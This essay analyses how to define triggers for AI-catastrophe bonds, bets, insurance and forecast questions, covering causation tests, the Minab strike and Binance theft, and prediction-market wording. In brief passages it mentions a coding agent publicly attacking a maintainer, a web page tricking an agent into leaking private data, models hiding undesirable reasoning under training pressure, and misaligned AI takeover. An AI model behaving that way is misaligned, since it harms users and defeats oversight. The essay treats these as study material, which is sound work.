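| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Nobody identified the operator or the model |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
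| OpenAI allegedly failed to report violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI might have detected the danger but did not cause it |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-made news | Escalate | Linked incidents across borders |
| A Russian-linked network planted false stories in AI training data | Escalate | More than 280 websites |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an identifiable role. Five incidents escalated, but none clearly met SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The framework is therefore far more sensitive than SB 53.

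The results for the Grok images and the psychological harm deserve more caution. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases escalated because the fourth criterion combined many small harms, which then passed the severity test. But they also report that neither case reached Level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each reached Level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding categories together, so read strictly, both cases failed the test. Regulators did treat the harm as severe, so the result may well be right, but it came from the assessors' judgement rather than the wording. If a contract relied on this result, the losing side would dispute it on those grounds.

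The sample is also small, and its two Russian cases are not fully independent because they share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The same team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and did the scoring, and its members accept that other assessors might have reached different results.

Gomez and colleagues draw on the test and a reading of current laws to identify four patterns that lead rules to miss harm. One is waiting for confirmed harm when the developer can see only the dangerous event, such as a theft of weights, and the damage happens elsewhere. Their example is SB 53, which they quote as requiring death, injury or property damage after a theft, but that wording comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers. The definition for developers' own reports omits property damage, so the gap is slightly wider than they suggest.

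SB 53 and the EU AI Act both assess each incident alone, with no rule for adding incidents up. Millions of fake images are a severe harm, even though a single one may be only a moderate harm. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap in their study of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU.

Rules can also use thresholds that nobody can test in practice. To apply the EU's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant legal duty, decide what breaches each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are much easier to apply, but they leave out moderate incidents, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. Gomez and colleagues consider DORA's several measurable thresholds a reasonable compromise.

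They trace much of this to missing foundations. A trigger depends on agreed categories of harm, and these depend on data that somebody holds, so better wording cannot make up for missing data. They also propose adjusting severity for vulnerable victims, such as children. This is sensible for regulators, but it would add another judgement to a contract.

### Harm without a beginning or an end

The fourth pattern is to treat a continuing harm as an event. Psychological harm from chatbots has no starting date and affects people in many countries at once. A trigger that only requires this harm to exist is always met, and therefore uninformative, while one that requires a distinct event is never met.

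Gomez and colleagues suggest a trigger based on abnormal change instead. Banks already handle fraud similarly, expecting some losses every month and escalating only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, developers and regulators would have to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and decide how large a rise, over what period, should count. The first two steps are far from complete. OpenAI has published the share of users who show signs of a mental-health crisis. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for the potential to disempower users and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. These figures measure different things, so they can't be added together, and each is a one-off measurement.

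The weak point of a trigger based on an abnormal rise in harm is the choice of baseline. If the trigger fires when a harm is 20% above the previous year's level, a harm that grows by 15% a year would double in five years without setting it off. A fixed baseline year solves this, but then growth in the number of users could set off the trigger unless it measures harm per user. Better detection can also look like more harm. Schwab and colleagues cite figures from the AI Incident Database showing 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. This would exceed most tolerances, though part of it may reflect more reporting. A developer that runs its own detection software could also lower the measured rate by adjusting the software. An abnormal rise is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it is a poor basis for a payment.

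### The case for a simple, high threshold

A single high threshold, such as 10,000 deaths, would exclude nearly everything in the test above. For a bet or a bond, that is largely an advantage. Sceptics can accept it because they do not expect ordinary software failures to kill 10,000 people, and people who fear catastrophe can accept it because the disasters they fear are much larger. A high threshold also makes disputes over injuries, property and indirect harm matter less, because a disaster that far exceeds the threshold will exceed it under almost any definition, as COVID-19 did.

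A higher threshold makes disputes less frequent, but it doesn't make any given payout easier to agree on. Suppose that the yearly chance of a disaster that kills at least x people is proportional to 1/x, and that one with at least 1,000 deaths happens once a decade on average. Disasters with between 800 and 1,200 deaths, close enough to a threshold of 1,000 to cause an argument, would then happen about once in 24 years. With a threshold of 10,000, the equivalent disasters, with 8,000 to 12,000 deaths, would happen about once in 240 years, so the parties to a ten-year contract would probably never see one. But disasters above the threshold also become ten times rarer, so there are still about four borderline cases for every ten disasters above the threshold.

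Nor does a high number help with the cause, which was what held up the bet between Rees and Pinker.

Gomez and colleagues' main objection, that high thresholds miss moderate harms, is strong for reporting rules, where a false alarm wastes an afternoon for some officials but a missed warning could lead to deaths. If a bond is triggered falsely, investors lose their principal, so it makes sense to accept more misses. A government could use both, with low and varied thresholds for reports and a high, simple one for payouts.

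Parties could also avoid the phrase "single incident" by applying the high threshold to a whole year's harm, as an annual aggregate bond does with losses. This would remove the need to decide whether five outages were one event, but someone would have to decide whether AI had caused each small harm. With thousands of suicides or car crashes to examine, that could take longer than an argument over one event. An annual total is therefore practical only if it leaves out small incidents, for example those with fewer than 100 deaths. Parties would again need to define an incident to apply that minimum, but the definition would matter less, because a mistake about one incident would change the total slightly instead of deciding the whole result.

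## What it means for AI to have caused the harm

Most triggers for AI catastrophe require that AI caused the harm. "Caused" can mean at least five things, so two parties can agree on every fact of a disaster and still disagree about whether it met the trigger. This happens because most disasters have several causes. A bridge might collapse because software miscalculated a load, an engineer approved the design without checking it, and a contractor bought cheap steel.

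### Five tests

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| But-for cause | Would the harm have happened without the AI system? |
| Proximate cause | Did the harm follow closely from what the AI system did, with no independent act in between? |
| Primary cause | Was the AI system the most important cause? |
| Material contribution | Did the AI system contribute more than trivially, even if the harm might have happened anyway? |
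| Increase in probability | How much more likely did the AI system make the harm? |

Courts commonly begin with the but-for test, under which something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Used alone, the test includes too much. There would be no cyberattacks without electricity, but nobody blames the power company for them. The test can also include too little. Suppose two companies' AI agents each send a mistaken order to shut down a power station, and either order would have been enough. The blackout would still have happened if only one agent had sent the order, so under the but-for test neither agent caused it.

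The drafters also have to say what "without the AI system" means. If a self-driving truck kills a pedestrian, the alternative might be no truck at all, or a human driver on the same road who could have hit the same person.

A shipping case from 1922 shows how proximate cause narrows the but-for test. Two merchant ships collided in a wartime convoy. The convoy would not have existed without the war, but the collision resulted directly from faulty navigation, so the court held that insurance against war risks did not cover it. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) cites the case as one where a but-for link was not enough. The weakness of the proximate-cause test is that nobody can measure how close a connection has to be.

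A primary-cause test requires the parties to rank the causes, and they have no common scale for comparing a software error with a careless approval. A material-contribution test avoids the ranking, and California's SB 53 uses a version of it. It also suits harm that builds up from many small contributions, where Gomez and colleagues found that but-for tests fail. But once most engineers and programmers use AI at work, AI will have contributed something to most accidents, and the parties will argue about what "material" means.

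### What existing questions require

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited readers to forecast about 30 developments in AI. One question is how many thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage an AI system will cause within three days. Its wording appears in a copy on the prediction market Manifold, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*. AI has to be the "primary cause" of the harm, which Carlini explains in terms of who is "legally (or morally) at fault". Deaths count if a self-driving car was at fault. A bridge collapse counts if an AI system designed the bridge and no human reviewed the design. If an engineer worked with an AI system known to be fallible and signed off on the result, the failure is the engineer's.

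The bridge example gives a rule that outsiders can check, because a signature leaves a record. But an engineer who must approve 200 designs a day may sign without understanding them, and an AI company could keep its product out of the count by making every customer sign. The rule can also conflict with moral fault. If a manager skipped a compulsory review, the collapse would count as caused by the AI system, although many people would blame the manager. Legal fault is no easier to apply, since courts hold people and companies liable rather than software. Carlini's self-driving car example makes sense only if readers ask whether a human who drove that way would have been at fault.

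Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* combines two tests. The incident must be a "direct consequence" of the AI's decisions, actions or output, which is close to proximate cause, and it must be one that would not have happened without AI. In the comments, the question's creator applied these tests to misuse. A disaster counts if a person orders it and leaves the planning to an AI system, but not if the system only served as a research assistant. The question would resolve No if terrorists used ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb they could have made from a manual, but Yes if ChatGPT invented a new type of bomb with a much bigger explosion.

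The author planned to resolve a year as N/A if it had only borderline cases. One commenter objected that this would cancel profits people had already made, and suggested resolving to a percentage instead. The author was willing to consider 50% but thought finer percentages would be too subjective.

Insurers face the same uncertainty. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it is often unclear whether AI caused a loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, was the product that failed or was just part of the background. The paper cites an exclusion for losses "arising out of" generative AI, which could cover more of these roles than either forecast question does. Drafters would settle more cases by stating which of the four roles count than by using the word "caused".

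### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American airstrike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At the $10 million per death used in Manifold's question, the harm comes to $1.57 billion. That passes the question's threshold, so only whether AI caused the harm is in doubt.

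US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that it helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

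The but-for test gives no clear answer. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic problem to an intelligence record that the military had not adequately updated after the site changed. Planners working by hand from the same record could have chosen the same target. But 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds on average, and at a slower pace planners might have checked the site or never reached it. The result depends on whether "without AI" means the same target list or only as many targets as people could have prepared themselves.

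AI can also make such a strike more likely without making any mistakes, by letting an air force hit more targets. Suppose 0.5% of targets are based on outdated records. An air force that hits 200 targets should expect one wrong strike, and one that hits 1,000 should expect five. This would fit the view of former officials cited by O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. AI could cancel this effect if it also caught enough of the outdated records.

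Material contribution is easier to establish, if Bloomberg's report is correct. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports this finding, but its headline mentions only the AI system. Someone who read only the headline would think the strike met a primary-cause test, which the reported finding does not support. Under Carlini's rule, human approval would make the strike a human failure, but the parties could dispute whether somebody with so little time had really reviewed the target.

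If a trigger named one company's model, the parties could agree that AI contributed to the harm and still be unable to settle whether that model did. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*.

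### The Binance theft

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the exchange's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool, which gave the attackers information about his colleagues. In September, they offered another engineer a job at a fake company and got him to download a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script. It emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, and the attackers then moved on to other currencies.

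According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), Ori Segal, who runs a cybersecurity company, said that Binance's AI tool was the only new element. He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model". This does not show that the hackers could have managed without the tool. But they already controlled one engineer's computer, so they might have reached the other two by a different route, perhaps a few weeks later. In that case, AI was a but-for cause of the theft on 29 October but not of Binance eventually losing the money. That difference could decide whether a trigger with a deadline is met.

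The answer is clearer under the narrower tests. Criminals planned and carried out the theft, so AI was not the primary cause and was most likely not the proximate cause either. The person who wrote Manifold's question would presumably have treated the tool as a mere instrument. AI probably did make a material contribution, since the hackers used it in a step that brought them closer to the wallets. The size of the loss does not affect the result. Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, but the remaining $3.45 billion was well over $1 billion.

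### A pathogen, a chatbot and some textbooks

Suppose somebody uses advice from a chatbot and several textbooks to make a pathogen that kills 20,000 people. Investigators recover the conversations. Some of the chatbot's advice is also in the textbooks, and some is clearer than anything in them.

Suppose also that, in earlier trials with harmless substitutes, 4% of people with similar skills succeeded using textbooks alone and 6% succeeded when they also had the chatbot. Among 100 people with both, about six would succeed, and about four of these would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the chatbot made the difference in a successful case is then:

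chance that AI made the difference = (rate with AI − rate without AI) ÷ rate with AI = (6% − 4%) ÷ 6% = 1/3

The formula assumes that the chatbot never misled anybody who would otherwise have succeeded. If it sometimes did, the true figure is higher than a third.

The chatbot raised the success rate by half, which many people would call a material contribution. But the pathogen would, more likely than not, have existed without it. To reverse that, the chatbot would have to more than double the success rate. An increase from 4% to 10%, for example, gives a 60% chance that the pathogen would not have existed without the chatbot. The general rate would matter much less in a particular case if the conversations showed that the maker had been stuck for a year until the chatbot found his mistake.

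Sceptics and people who fear AI disagree about these success rates. They could agree beforehand on how to run the trials and which result to use, though trials of one model give little evidence about its successor.

| Test | Minab strike | Binance theft | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |
| Proximate cause | Probably not, if a human decided | Probably not | Probably not |
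| Primary cause | Probably not | No | No |
| Material contribution | Yes, if Maven recommended the site | Probably | Probably |
| Increase in probability | Probably, through the number of strikes | Probably, by an unknown amount | Yes, from 4% to 6% |

In all three cases a human made the decisive choice or probably did. A trigger that requires AI to be the primary cause would leave out most misuse, including some of the disasters that worry people most. A trigger based on material contribution would include misuse, but it would also include many events that a sceptic would attribute to war or crime. The parties need to agree on which trigger to use when they set the price, because the choice determines what they are insuring or betting on, and no investigation can make it for them.

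### How insurers dealt with NotPetya

Insurers have fought over the similar question of whether a government was behind a cyberattack, because property insurance commonly excludes war. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to at least 64 countries. It infected 10,000 computers at the drugmaker Merck within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

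Its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia had "very likely" organized the attack. The CIA and later the UK also blamed Russia, which denied it and pointed out that the malware had hit Russian systems too, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026).

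The courts never decided who was responsible for the attack. In May 2023, the New Jersey Appellate Division upheld a ruling for Merck because the exclusion required military action, and an attack on a civilian software company did not qualify, regardless of who launched it. Insurers had to prove that an exclusion applied, and the judges interpreted exclusions narrowly. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, which criticizes the trial court's decision from the insurers' side, argues that the ruling ignored the meaning of "hostile". Merck and the remaining insurers reportedly settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and before the state's Supreme Court could rule (Insurance Journal, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*, 2024). The food company Mondelez had settled a similar case in November 2022, also without a finding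 on the attack's origin, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation*.

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, responded with new policy wordings. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, a model clause from November 2021, excludes state cyber operations. The main factor in attributing an attack is whether the government of the country where the affected computer is attributes it to another state. While that government is deciding, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and "no loss shall be paid". If the government takes an unreasonable time, stays silent or says it cannot tell, the insurer must prove attribution with other evidence.

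Unlike the terms of the bet between Rees and Pinker, this clause has a fallback for an unknown cause. But the insurer keeps the money during the wait, and the clause sets no date after which the wait becomes unreasonable. The answer also depends on where each computer is located, so after an attack like NotPetya, one company could need findings from dozens of governments.

The association's later model, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dates from January 2023 and gives governments a smaller role. The insurer and the customer consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include an official attribution. Outside a war, the exclusion applies only if the attack does major damage to a country's essential services, security or defence. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* explains that other versions of the model clauses omit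 the paragraph on attribution. The reinsurer Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) stays closer to the 2021 approach. It allows a reasonable inference at first, then requires the insurer to prove attribution if the government is slow or silent.

The difference could have mattered for Binance. *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the FBI blamed a North Korean group within five days of the theft. North Korea denied it. Suppose a policy would have covered the theft if not for these exclusions. Under the 2021 clause, the insurer could refuse to pay if it established that North Korea was responsible, but the FBI's view would be the main factor only for computers in the United States. Under the 2023 clause, the insurer would probably have to pay whether or not North Korea was responsible, because a theft from one exchange did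 not stop a country from functioning. The newer clause avoids many disputes about attribution by making the severity of the harm decisive.

Lloyd's chief underwriting officer sorted the market's clauses on state-backed cyber attacks into seven types, three of which Lloyd's was phasing out (Turk 2024, *State backed cyber attack wordings*). In March 2026 Simmons & Simmons described the new wordings as largely untested, and noted that customers need a quick answer while insurers need time to investigate. Insurers may therefore pay the immediate costs of responding to an attack while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim.

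### Removing the cause from the trigger

A harm-only trigger avoids all these questions. It might fire if a sudden disaster of any kind kills 10 million people in a single year. The strongest objection is that it would also pay out for pandemics and wars unrelated to AI, so a sceptic would be selling insurance against every kind of catastrophe.

The parties can allow for this in the price. Suppose other disasters have a 0.5% chance of reaching the threshold each year. If a sceptic adds 0.1 percentage points for AI and a worried buyer adds 2, they put the chance of the trigger firing at 0.6% and 2.5%, and each would expect to gain from a contract priced at 1.5%. The parties could also exclude earthquakes and storms, whose causes public agencies identify quickly. Excluding pandemics would bring back the problem of establishing their origin.

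This reply works for a bond or a bet, but it means that much of the contract concerns a risk on which the parties agree. Their estimates differ by a factor of about four, but would differ by a factor of 20 if the trigger required AI to have caused the harm. After the trigger fired, the sceptic would put the chance that AI was responsible at one in six and the buyer at four in five. A government that had to shut down its AI laboratories on this basis could reasonably refuse.

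### Making the party with the logs prove its case

Drafters can instead decide who loses if the cause stays unknown. Under a presumption, the claimant has to show that an AI system was involved in the process that failed. AI then counts as the cause unless the developer proves otherwise from its records. Developers would have a reason to keep good logs and hand them over, whereas under an ordinary burden of proof they might gain from having none.

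Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which can include how developers trained the system, what it encountered in use and how it misunderstood or misjudged its task. For example, if a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the page and the agent's weak defences both contributed. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs and documentation, which would help investigators identify both causes.

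The best objection is that an innocent developer may be unable to prove that its system did not cause the harm. Its logs might record what the system did but not what would have happened without it, and if anybody can download the model, the developer has no logs. A model's written reasoning may also mislead investigators. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which strong training pressure on a model's reasoning led the model to hide undesirable behaviour.

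A narrower presumption resolves much of this. The developer would only have to show that the system did not produce a specified output or take a specified action, and logs can be used to show this. The presumption would not apply to copies outside the developer's control, so the parties would have to cover open models in another way.

The drafters should also apply the presumption against whoever holds the records, who may not be the developer. Binance was the victim of the hack, but it also ran the AI tool that the hackers used, so it probably held the logs. If it claimed under an AI insurance policy, a presumption in its favour would reward it for withholding them. For Minab, the Pentagon would hold many of the relevant records, and it might rather lose a contract dispute than disclose how it chooses targets.

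### Paying according to confidence

A contract can also scale its payment to the probability that AI was the cause. For the pathogen, a $200 million bond would pay a third, about $67 million, while a bond that pays only if AI was more likely than not the cause would pay nothing. As with proportional payouts for hurricanes, a litigant then gains less from a small change in the estimate.

The probability that AI caused the harm is itself somebody's judgement, which is why the Manifold question's creator rejected fine percentages. Verbal levels are no safer. In Kroll's finding, "high confidence" described the strength of the evidence and "very likely" described the conclusion, so a contract that paid on "high confidence" would have to specify which it meant. And if AI either made the difference or did not, the correct payment is all or nothing, so a payment of one-third is always wrong.

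The parties can reduce the subjectivity by defining each level as a range of numbers and taking the median of several assessors who work separately. Even if the parties never learn the truth, they can still want payments that are right on average, as insurers with many contracts usually do. In a treaty, the levels could lead to different duties instead of different payments. A 20% chance that AI caused a disaster might justify an inspection, and an 80% chance might justify a halt.

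### Relying on a named body

Finally, the trigger can depend on a finding that a named body publishes by a set date, as in the terms that settled the bet between Rees and Pinker.

Minab provides the strongest objection. The military opened an investigation in March 2026 and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In late October, almost eight months after the strike, it still had not published its findings. The investigators with the best access worked for the government that had carried out the attack. The FBI attributed the Binance theft in less than a week, but it was accusing a foreign adversary. An official body's speed may depend on whom its findings would embarrass. The UN mission was more independent and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but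 that finding does not establish whether AI caused it.

The parties can meet this objection by appointing their own panel in advance, paying it regardless of what it concludes, and giving it one question with a standard of proof. For example, they could ask whether the deaths would more likely than not have been avoided if people had done the AI system's work at human speed. That wording specifies the comparison, which the but-for test leaves open in the Minab case. The panel still couldn't force anyone to produce evidence, but the contract can put some pressure on the parties. If one of them refuses to hand over its logs within 60 days, the panel assumes that the logs would have supported the other side.

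## Forecast questions, markets and bets

Public forecast questions about AI rarely come with a paid panel or a right to see anyone's logs. On Manifold, a volunteer typically writes the question, clarifies it in the comments and decides the result, while traders bet with a play currency called mana. People still quote the probabilities as estimates of the danger from AI, so it matters which events each question would count.

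### What existing questions count

Thresholds for an AI catastrophe vary widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also uses $100 billion, but its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher, at more than 1 million. Its definition also includes intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

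A question's thresholds for deaths and damage can also be badly matched. Manifold's question about $1 billion of losses values a death at $10 million. At that rate, 50 deaths amount to $500 million, so the institute's threshold for damage is 200 times as high as its threshold for deaths. One airliner crash could meet the threshold for deaths, but the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 would fall far short of the threshold for damage.

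Thresholds set as a percentage of the world population have a similar problem, though they look simpler. The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. Nearly 4% of them would die in that time anyway, so under a literal reading, a disaster that killed 8% of humanity would qualify. The same disaster would not qualify in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), which requires the population to shrink by at least 10% within five years. If the institute's question covered only excess deaths, ordinary deaths would not count toward its threshold.

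Clauses about the role of AI cause more problems. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* has a source (an official report or an article by a major news organization) and a fallback (it resolves No if nobody documents a case). AI must be a "primary cause", as in Carlini's wording. But the question's creator has said that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count once they added up to 1,000, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. If a fleet killed 1,000 people where human drivers would have killed 5,000, the question would resolve Yes even though the fleet had saved 4,000 lives. The $1 billion question is inconsistent about cumulative harm. It excludes cumulative damage from several incidents, yet one of its examples of a qualifying event is a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves.

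Some wordings exclude almost everything or almost nothing. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* excludes any incident whose risks the operators knew about but ignored. Major developers publish assessments of what their models might do, so a trader who had bet on No could argue that the developers had foreseen almost any disaster. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* has a threshold of $100 million in damage during 2026 and counts any AI system that "operates in ways not intended by its developers", a phrase that describes most software bugs. It also counts economic harm from market disruptions, which other questions exclude. Traders gave it a 25% chance in May 2026, but two of them could have agreed on that number while imagining completely different events.

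Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* is a more careful attempt that defines nearly every word of its title. "An" means that the deaths must have the same source, and "disaster" means that the AI did something most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. But the definitions don't settle one of the most important cases, in which a laboratory uses AI to design a pathogen that escapes. When a trader asked whether this would count, the creator had not decided. The answer would depend on how clearly people had blundered, how good the laboratory's safety record was and how much the AI had contributed to the pathogen's virulence. The creator, scrooge mcduck, later called it "shameful for a market maker to have big ambiguities" in *scrooge mcduck's Shortform*, and considered synthetic plagues a massive risk.

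### Why "existential catastrophe" resisted definition

The Forecasting Research Institute had more time and expertise than a volunteer on Manifold, but it struggled with the largest harms. In a 2023 study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse means that, for at least a million years starting before 2100, the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population stays below 1 million.

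They had wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One of them, posting as Jhrosenberg in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, explained that after interviewing experts they could not find satisfying criteria for that phrase or for an "unrecoverable dystopia". Both depend on what humanity could otherwise have achieved, which nobody can observe. The definition they adopted uses quantities that someone could in principle measure, but it leaves out a world in which AI systems permanently rule a billion well-fed people.

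In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt suggested wording for a takeover by AI systems, though he regretted that it had to be so complex. The systems would have to be in control, and either nobody intended them as successors or they were importantly misaligned with the people who appointed them. They would count as misaligned if those people would think, in hindsight, that it would have been much better to keep control or appoint better-aligned systems. This wording is closer to what many worried people fear, but whoever resolves the question would have to guess what those people would think, and they might be dead.

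Even the measurable definition can't be resolved in time, because nobody can confirm by 2100 that poverty will last a million years. Researchers can still use it to find out what people believe. In the study, the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in a group of people worried about AI and 0.12% in a group of sceptics.

The two groups nearly agreed about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The worried group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or lead to average well-being below 4 out of 10. Much of the dispute is about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. People who disagree sharply under one trigger can therefore nearly agree under another, although a thousand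 years is too long for a contract.

### How false firings shrink a disagreement

A trigger with a lower threshold resolves sooner, but false firings can make two opponents look closer than they are. With p, c and f as before (the yearly chance of catastrophe, the share caught and the false-firing rate), a forecaster should answer:

chance that the trigger fires = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Suppose, as earlier, that the trigger fires in 80% of catastrophes and in 1% of cases without one. A worried forecaster who puts catastrophe at 2% should then answer 1.6% + 0.98%, or about 2.6%. A sceptic who puts it at 0.1% should answer 0.08% + 1%, or about 1.1%. Their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 20, but their answers differ by a factor of only about 2.4. The table also shows the effect of a more accurate trigger.

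| | Sceptic | Worried forecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in a year | 0.1% | 2% | 20 |
| Answer if the false-firing rate is 1% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.4 |
| Answer if the false-firing rate is 0.05% | 0.13% | 1.65% | 13 |

More than nine-tenths of the sceptic's 1.1% comes from false firings. A funder who saw only the two answers might conclude that the forecasters broadly agreed and neither should change their mind much.

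The compression also limits what anyone can learn from the result. An observer might start out thinking the two forecasters are equally likely to be right. If the trigger never fired falsely, one firing would raise the observer's confidence in the worried forecaster from 50% to 95%. With a false-firing rate of 1%, one firing would raise it to only 71%.

A reader who knows the error rates can recover each person's belief by subtracting f from the answer and dividing by c − f. But a small error in f can badly distort the result for the sceptic, whose whole answer is about as large as f. If the sceptic had assumed a false-firing rate of 0.5%, the answer would be about 0.6%, and a reader who assumed 1% would calculate a negative chance of catastrophe. Question writers should therefore also ask forecasters for their estimate of the false-firing rate, or for the chance that the trigger fires and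 a separately defined catastrophe has happened.

The 2026 survey shows a pattern that compression could explain. The median expert gave a 62% chance of the event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In the institute's 2022 tournament, however, superforecasters had considered extinction from AI much less likely than AI experts did. The forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure. Someone can expect such incidents and still think that AI will never threaten civilization. The surveys involved different people and dates, so the comparison is only suggestive, but agreement about the smaller event clearly does not imply agreement about extinction.

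### Bets on extinction

Raising the threshold to extinction removes almost all false firings, but then nobody would be alive to collect on a correct Yes bet. A trader who thinks extinction is 30% likely therefore has no financial reason to buy Yes at 10%. Betting on No also earns little if the deadline is distant. On a play-money question that closes in 2100, a trader who buys No at 98% earns about 2% in total over 73 years.

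Such prices behave like opinion polls, as scrooge mcduck argued, and a reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called these questions "mana-weighted polls". A poll can be useful, but the traders' money does not make it more accurate. Metaculus does not use trading, so its forecasters don't buy shares that can never pay out. But a forecaster who answers lbiii's (2024) question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, will wait until 2100 for a final score. The community forecast on it was 2%.

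One fix is to close the market early. Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone, created a Manifold question that cancels before the date it asks about but lets traders keep any profit from buying and selling. They can therefore gain by betting on extinction, but only if other traders become more worried. Kendiukhov listed questions on whether Yudkowsky would say he was more than 50% sure that AI would kill everyone within a year. Those can pay out while people are alive, but Yudkowsky controls the result.

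Another fix is to ask about smaller disasters, which would leave survivors to collect on their bets. The question about 10 million deaths belongs to a series with different thresholds. Traders put the chance of an AI disaster before 2040 at 78% for at least 100 deaths, 36% for 10,000, 25% for 1 million, 16% for 100 million and 7% for 1 billion. These probabilities imply that a disaster that killed at least 1 million people would have a 64% chance of killing at least 100 million. The estimates are rough, since only nine people had traded on the 10 million question. The series also cannot test the view that AI will do little harm until it suddenly kills everyone, because someone who holds that view would expect the smaller thresholds to stay unmet until the end. The series' creator finds that view implausible.

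### Paying the pessimist in advance

The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made a different kind of bet, whose terms Caplan (2017) published in full. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, so that Yudkowsky could spend the money even if the world later ended. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that is not aligned with human values has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

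The terms cover most of the parts that a trigger needs:

- If any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, the world has not ended and Caplan wins.
- If everything appears normal, the bet treats the world as not ended, even if an AI might be deceiving everybody.
- If the official price index disappears or becomes unreliable, the two men agree on another or ask a third party.
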